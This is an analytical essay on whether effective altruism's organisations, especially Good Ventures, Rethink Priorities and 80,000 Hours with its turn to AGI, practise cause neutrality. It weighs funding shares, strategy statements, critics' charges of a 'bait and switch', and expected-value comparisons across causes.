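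Karnofsky also mentions practical benefits, such as having experienced staff in place if the foundation's priorities change. He had recently changed his own mind about several issues, including the risks of advanced AI, as he described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). Tremlett complained that organisations use neutrality itself as an excuse for supporting many causes, but none of Karnofsky's arguments does this. His arguments also don't justify an ordinary donor splitting $1,000 between three causes, since he doesn't think the approach makes sense even for someone giving $100,000 a year.

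### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In June 2024, Open Philanthropy's main funder, Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna), announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes" and by default would not enter new ones. These sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and it kept all its main focus areas. Good Ventures said it had spread its leaders' time and energy too thinly and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities for impact.

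Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), posted on the EA Forum, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one example of a new area the foundation wouldn't fund. A contributor from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replying to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, said the foundation had also stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Respondents to the supplementary survey of 2023 would have given wild animals about 5 per cent of the community's resources.

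Several of the reasons Moskovitz gave in the comments on Berger's post fit the norm. He wasn't yet convinced that money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, which is a judgement about impact. He also thought that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer than money. A neutral donor should consider this, because a grant that uses up a lot of the scarcest resource may prevent something better. Moskovitz also worried that work on digital minds would make people think that concern about AI depends on machines becoming conscious, and so damage AI safety. He may have been wrong about this, as several commenters thought, but it is still an argument about consequences.

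Another of Moskovitz's reasons doesn't fit the norm. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, a network concerned with reasoning and AI that overlaps with effective altruism, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He preferred to "leave potential value on the table". Oliver Habryka, whose organisation could no longer get grants, replied that funders should judge such projects by their effect on AI risk, not by the community they come from. Moskovitz said he couldn't know every grantee but felt responsible for them all.

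This is an openly admitted exception to the norm, but an unusual one, because he was avoiding a burden rather than protecting a favourite cause. Pummer would count that burden as a sacrifice, which might make the choice permissible but wouldn't make it neutral. Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again in October 2025, so at least that exclusion wasn't permanent.

### Who compares the causes?

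A community that took cause neutrality seriously would probably put a lot of work into comparing causes. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 only 2 per cent of the resources that effective altruists spent on setting priorities went to comparing specific interventions across causes. The rest went to ranking whole causes or to finding the best options within one. It also thinks the current list of causes owes more to the research available at the time, and to the cities and academic communities where early members lived, than to systematic comparison. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Marcus Davis of the same organisation describes many decisions between causes as "vibes-based". *Doing Prioritization Better* suggests this is partly because many researchers work with funds that can only go to one cause.

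Rethink Priorities has an interest in saying this, because it does the kind of research it thinks is missing. The 2 per cent figure also excludes the ranking of whole causes, which is another way of being neutral. But if its history of the list of causes is right, this is probably the best evidence that the community doesn't follow the norm. Members can be willing to move between global health, animals and catastrophic risks without asking why those are the options.

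In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which it describes as ["cause-neutral"]. Its researchers estimate what an additional dollar would achieve in each of several charitable funds, and convert the results into a common unit, one year of human life. They do this separately for worldviews that differ on how much animals matter, how much the future matters and how much risk to accept, then combine the results, giving more weight to the worldviews they find more credible. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the first round distributed more than $700,000.

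One input shows how much guesswork this involves. To estimate how many hens a dollar frees from cages, the researchers took a charity's own figure of 2, multiplied it by 6 to 15 because campaigns speed up reform, and then cut it by 70 per cent because future money will probably achieve less than past money. They averaged the result with an outside estimate of 2 to 44 hens and got about 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. They described the 70 per cent as a rough guess. Because they had published the method, a reader could question it, and one of the researchers found and corrected a typing error in the range while answering him.

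The fund is neutral between the options in its model, but the model leaves some out. Rethink Priorities deliberately chose funds from the three established cause areas and needed usable data on each, so a cause that nobody has studied can't be included. A commenter on the launch announcement worried that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health. Publishing the assumptions helps with this, since donors who disagree can enter their own and see how the allocation changes.

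### Suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis described a way to recognise biased reasoning about causes. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. This would be a surprising coincidence, because even when two aims overlap, the best option for one is rarely the best for the other, just as the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the best players. More likely, Oliver loves opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

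Lewis saw the same pattern among effective altruists who came to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly, but concluded that the poverty or animal charity they already supported was the best way to improve it. They would call direct work on the far future speculative without checking whether the effects of malaria nets on it were any less speculative. Lewis admitted that he had argued this way for global poverty. He added that such people may still be right, and that some have good reasons to reject the case for the far future. But if everyone accepts a major new argument and nobody changes cause, something has probably gone wrong.

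A stable budget is also some reason to doubt that a funder is cause neutral. Animal welfare received about 10 per cent of Coefficient Giving's money in both 2017 and 2025. If the foundation divided its money according to how much good the next dollar would do in each cause, we might expect eight years of new evidence to have changed the shares. Two rounded figures can't show that it reserved a fixed share for animals, but it would be worth asking how it arrived at the same share.

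Agreement on a single cause can be suspicious too. Suppose one person joined to help the poor and another to help farm animals, and both now work on AI risk. If they have come to care more about the long-run future, there is no coincidence to explain. But if each says that AI work is also the best way to achieve their original aim, their argument resembles Oliver's, and the money and jobs available in AI give them a motive to believe it. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of such reasoning among supporters of far-future causes, and wondered whether this was because of his own bias.

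He suggested checking whether people's conclusions depend on which cause they heard about first. The 2019 survey offers a crude version of this test. Rethink Charity found that, other things being equal, people who came to effective altruism through The Life You Can Save, which focuses on poverty, were 16 percentage points more likely to pick global poverty. Those coached by 80,000 Hours, even before its change of strategy, were 15 points more likely to pick the long-term future. These results suggest bias on both sides, but people often choose which organisation to approach because of what they already believe. Introductory courses could run a better test by randomising the order in which students read about malaria, factory farming and AI, then asking them a year later which cause they support.

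## Whether the turn to AI safety breaks the norm or applies it

The argument over AI safety and cause neutrality has centred on 80,000 Hours. It had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, while still researching careers in many other causes. In March 2025, it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work (80,000 Hours, 2025).

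In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own site and denied that its values had changed. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. It said the decision was probably right even through its "cause-impartial lens", but that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

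80,000 Hours stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI, and said it probably wouldn't publish new articles on topics with no bearing on AGI. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it would help the arrival of AGI go better. Older articles stayed online, and the job board still listed other jobs but set a higher bar for them. In replies to the announcement, the podcast team said that about 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that it expected about 80 per cent to do so over the next two years.

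In its review of the period to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported a new AI section on its website and a video about AI with more than five million views. It had also accepted fewer applicants for career advice, which cut the number of calls by about 20 per cent, and begun approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety. But in November 2026, it still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems.

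### A neutral organisation can reach a conclusion

A cause-neutral person may well favour one cause after comparing them, provided they had no favourite beforehand. In the replies to 80,000 Hours, a commenter called Akash described its turn to AI safety as a good application of cause neutrality, because the organisation had responded to new information. A member of CEA's staff said much the same, although CEA would keep promoting the principles of effective altruism rather than one cause. Another Forum user pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach cleaning either. In Schubert's terms, 80,000 Hours has become less cause-divergent and less cause-general, but neither change shows that it is less cause-impartial.

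MacAskill compares this to Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups from any sector. He thinks around 90 per cent of the companies it has recently backed work on AI, though the only source he could find gave a figure of over half for early 2024. If AI companies have the highest expected returns, an investor with no favourite sector would choose them. An investor who follows fashion would choose them too, so we can't tell from the list of investments which kind Y Combinator is.

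Hutchinson's test was whether an organisation would switch causes if persuaded that another was more effective. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls itself cause-neutral and says that its priorities "would change if we no longer thought" AI was the most pressing problem. That is the right promise by Hutchinson's test, but it is easy to make, and critics doubt that the organisation could keep it. Some of them also think that newcomers don't know what they are joining.

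### Do newcomers know what they are joining?

*Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?*, a 2025 post by an organiser of the student group EA Bath, describes one such newcomer, a member of the group interested in conservation and plant biology. She went to a student conference in London where about half the organisations focused on AI, and came back wondering whether effective altruists had much to offer someone like her. The organiser admitted to what the post calls a "bait and switch", mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students, and explaining how effective altruists compare causes without saying how unequal the results are.

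Several readers replied that neutrality means openness to any cause, not equal support for all of them. They were right about the norm, but a student could easily take "we are open to any cause" to mean "we would like to support yours". The complaint is about honesty, since a group could compare causes fairly and still mislead people about the result.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman to argue that the movement's founders deliberately deceived people, planning from the start to attract them with global poverty and then lead them to AI risk. Her best evidence is a 2011 forum exchange about the project that became 80,000 Hours. A high-school student remarked that the project always seemed to talk about "lives saved". An influential member of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right for its public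 face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety work, wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

These quotations show that some influential people wanted to keep AI in the background, which is hard to reconcile with the movement's commitment to openness. They don't show that the founders shared a plan to deceive. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animals and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. That could describe people who sincerely changed their minds. Techdirt also quotes a 2019 guide that warned effective altruists against this kind of bait and switch and told them to mention a wide range of causes.

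The 2025 announcement made 80,000 Hours more open about its priorities. In the replies, an organiser at the University of Chicago said that their group had already felt uncomfortable sending students to 80,000 Hours for general advice, because it knew how much the organisation favoured AI, and would now probably stop. Another commenter thought that sending students to an adviser whose advice could lead to only one conclusion would be a bait and switch. Someone else answered that if 80,000 Hours has strong views, it should say so rather than give "the mere appearance of openness". This seems right, since students can now go elsewhere if they want advice about other causes.

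### Could 80,000 Hours discover that it was wrong?

An EA Forum essay about the movement's loss of direction criticised 80,000 Hours for treating the analysis of causes as finished. An organisation that stops studying malaria and factory farming may not notice if one of them becomes a better use of people's careers than AI.

Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, replied that the analysis was not finished. The organisation's chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. This shows that staff still set priorities, but all of these problems concern AI. In 2025 80,000 Hours also reordered its list of pressing problems to reflect the views of researchers who study global catastrophic risks. These researchers are well placed to compare AI with pandemics,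 but less likely to notice that the organisation has been neglecting the welfare of chickens.

How much effort an organisation should put into checking its conclusion depends on how confident it is and how much time it has. Suppose 50 staff each produce 1 unit of good a year by working on AI, and there is a 10 per cent chance that another cause would let them produce 2 each. If one person spends a year looking for a better cause, the organisation loses 1 unit. Say this person has a one-in-four chance of finding the better cause if it exists. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.25 × 50, or 1.25 units for every year after the switch, which makes up for the lost unit within a year. If the chance of a better cause is only 2 per cent, the expected gain falls to 0.25 units a year and takes four years to make up the loss, by which time AGI may have arrived.

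So a neutral organisation that is very confident about AI and expects AGI soon could reasonably do little checking. It could also rely on other people's research, as long as that research exists and the organisation would act on it. Rethink Priorities does some of this research, but it estimates that very little of the community's research on priorities compares specific options across causes.

One commenter proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to conditions for reversing course, such as returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models hadn't passed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said in its announcement that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it names none in its May 2026 strategy. It says only that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work is likely by 2040, so critics would have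 to wait 14 years to hold it to that forecast. It chose this cautious date to keep the document from becoming outdated.

Fixed conditions also have problems. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) that in early 2025 people in AI came to expect AGI soon, then pushed their forecasts back in the second half of the year. In July 2026 he reported that forecasts had shortened again. An organisation that followed each swing would have changed its strategy twice in little more than a year. Benchmarks are also unreliable triggers, because models may pass them long before they can do most people's jobs. And a condition about AI progress wouldn't help if AI developed as expected but another cause turned out to be better. A public review on a fixed date, with outside critics and a comparison across causes, would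 probably be more useful.

### When AI safety becomes the goal

The Forum essay also warns that people who took up AI safety as a way of doing good might come to value it for its own sake. It opens with a fictionalised retreat for a former effective altruism group that has taken a neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 attendees are vegetarian or vegan, and a talk about earning money to give away puzzles or mildly offends some of them. The scene is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but the essay also describes how such a change could happen. Organisations tone down their aims to gain influence, and they recruit talented people who never shared those aims. They may have forgotten why they wanted influence by the time they have it.

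The writer had met several people who seemed unaware of existential risk even though they had taken an introductory course on AI risk. The course's simplest summary of the dangers listed discrimination, copyright infringement and accidents with self-driving cars before catastrophes. From an effective altruist's point of view, someone who takes a job in "AI safety" after such a course may do much less good than the job title suggests.

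Koehler shared several of these worries but rejected the description of 80,000 Hours. Koehler argued that nobody can aim at the good directly, so every organisation needs a nearer target. 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes in any cause and now aims at careers that help AGI go well, but its reason for choosing a target is the same. Its internal plan for the website is to raise readers' awareness of what AI could do, get them into better jobs, and teach them to think impartially and at the margin. Koehler accepted that this would make the site more complicated and put some people off. The essay's writer still doubted that the organisation could teach people how to choose a cause while focusing mostly on one cause.

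Koehler is right that every organisation needs a nearer target, but some targets are more likely than others to replace the original aim. If staff count everyone who takes a job labelled AI safety as a success, they have no reason to ask whether the job does any good. Also checking what the person works on and why it matters reduces that risk. 80,000 Hours appears to want to do this, but outsiders would need to see how it judges career changes to know whether it does.

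### The loss of a shared way in

80,000 Hours reports that 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said the organisation had been important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other answer. Rocky, a commenter replying to 80,000 Hours, was excited about the new direction but thought that smaller projects couldn't soon replace a trusted adviser with thirteen years of experience. Rocky wanted a separate brand for AI and a smaller version of the old service under the old name.

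80,000 Hours answered that it had considered a second website, but that building an audience for one would take time it might not have. It also wanted its main site to show how urgent it thought AI was. Bowerman added that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Chana Messinger, who runs its video programme, expected fewer newcomers but thought the change was worth it.

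Another commenter distinguished career advice, which anyone can set up a service to provide, from services that only one organisation can easily provide, such as the EA Forum. On this view, whoever runs the Forum has more of a duty to share it between causes. Probably Good already advised people across causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers helped those interested in animals. A Forum user later found 148 jobs that Probably Good had listed in four days, only 10 of them explicitly in AI safety. Advice on other causes is therefore still available, though a job listing is a poor substitute for a well-known organisation that introduces people to every cause.

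Losing this entry route doesn't breach cause neutrality, which doesn't require anyone to keep every cause equally visible. But a neutral organisation should count the loss as a drawback, because some of the people it no longer reaches would have done a lot of good, perhaps even in AI. 80,000 Hours did count it and judged that the benefits were larger, but published no estimate of either.

### Positions between the two sides

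In an October 2025 essay, MacAskill argued that effective altruism should help society through the transition to AGI while continuing its work on global health and animals. The work on the transition would include problems that AI safety usually leaves out, such as how people might use AI to seize power, what character AI systems should have, whether their welfare matters, and who should govern space. He rejected the views that effective altruism has served its purpose now that AI safety is a separate field and that it should return to its original causes.

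MacAskill suggests that these newer causes should make up about 30 per cent or more of the content of introductory courses, and that perhaps half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition to AGI. He also suggests that about 15 per cent of people should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30 per cent or more. He gives no calculation for these figures, but he expects an extra person to do more good in the newer causes than in AI safety, because the newer causes have hardly any route for recruits. In AI safety, by contrast, some companies now pay new researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, and fellowships train many more.

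MacAskill also worries that "principles-first" effective altruism can become an excuse for keeping the same causes. An organisation that protects its traditional mix of causes may be no more neutral than one devoted to AI, the usual target of complaints about neutrality. He doesn't want everyone to work on AI, though. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI won't surpass people within ten years, and he plans to reconsider his own focus after about five.

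Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined a more extreme view, that AGI will arrive so soon that work on other causes is pointless. They tested three arguments for it:

1. **Well-behaved AI will solve the other problems anyway.** The researchers replied that some problems need more than intelligence. AI might invent cheap cultured meat, but people may refuse to eat it and meat companies may lobby against it. AI could also make factory farming more profitable.
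2. **Badly behaved AI will kill everyone, so nothing else will matter.** Nuclear war could also make other work pointless, but few people conclude that we should work on nothing else. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90 per cent of cases.
3. **AI will change the world so unpredictably that we should wait.** The same uncertainty affects plans for AI safety. Some knowledge, such as what makes chickens suffer, will probably stay useful, and causes that pause their work may lose their experts.

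These replies work against the extreme view, but 80,000 Hours' position doesn't depend on it. As a commenter pointed out, AI can outweigh other causes without making them pointless. Suppose a campaign for hens would produce 10 units of good spread evenly over ten years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI makes its work irrelevant after five. The campaign's expected value is still 7.5 units. But if the same money would produce 20 units in AI safety, a neutral donor should choose AI safety. The Rethink Priorities team said it deliberately left this comparison out.

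### What the disagreement depends on

If cause neutrality is about how to choose a cause, then whether 80,000 Hours followed it depends on how it reached its conclusion and whether it could change its mind. MacAskill's definition and Schubert's concepts support this reading. People who apply cause neutrality to the outcome instead will object to any organisation that devotes itself to one cause. Their view is closer to a case for diversification, which may be a good policy for a whole community even if each organisation in it specialises.

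The forecast behind the strategy looks better in late 2026 than it did when 80,000 Hours made it. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his expected date for AGI had moved about a year closer. The best models could often complete software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and he thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2028. He still saw a good chance that this would take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remained bad at messy work such as running a shop.

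But a commenter called zdgroff, who works on AI, replied to 80,000 Hours that an earlier date for AGI doesn't by itself make AGI more dangerous. He added that ranking existential risk first seems to require longtermism, and perhaps a willingness to let tiny chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else. Koehler thought the risk was high enough that the ranking didn't depend on tiny chances, though it might require people to care somewhat about future generations.

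If 8 billion people have 40 years left to live on average, they would lose roughly 320 billion years of life in an extinction. At the $100 per year of life that Karnofsky gave for malaria nets in 2016, $1 billion buys 10 million years. AI safety would match this if $1 billion cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 32,000, even if we ignore everyone not yet born. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a person's, Karnofsky's figures imply that $1 billion spent on campaigns for hens buys the equivalent of a billion human years, so AI safety would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 320 to match them. Someone who thinks $1 billion would reduce the risk by an amount between these two figures should rank AI safety above malaria nets, but would need to count future generations to rank it above campaigns for hens.

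It also matters how easily 80,000 Hours could return to other causes. It paused its headhunting programme in 2021 and revived it in 2023, partly because AGI seemed closer, and its researchers could return to malaria or animals in the same way. Its staff and audience would be harder to change. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that it had grown to 50 staff, and an "AI-focused internal culture" is now among its stated values. People who joined because of AI will probably be slower to conclude that something else matters more.

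Whatever happens with AI, groups can change what they tell newcomers. The EA Bath organiser suggested saying that effective altruists aim to be cause-neutral, but that most of the funding and jobs are in AI safety and other longtermist causes. A commenter doubted the claim about funding, and Moore's estimates support that doubt. It would be more accurate to say that global health receives the most money, that AI dominates much of the career advice and many of the conferences, and that few effective altruists fund conservation.
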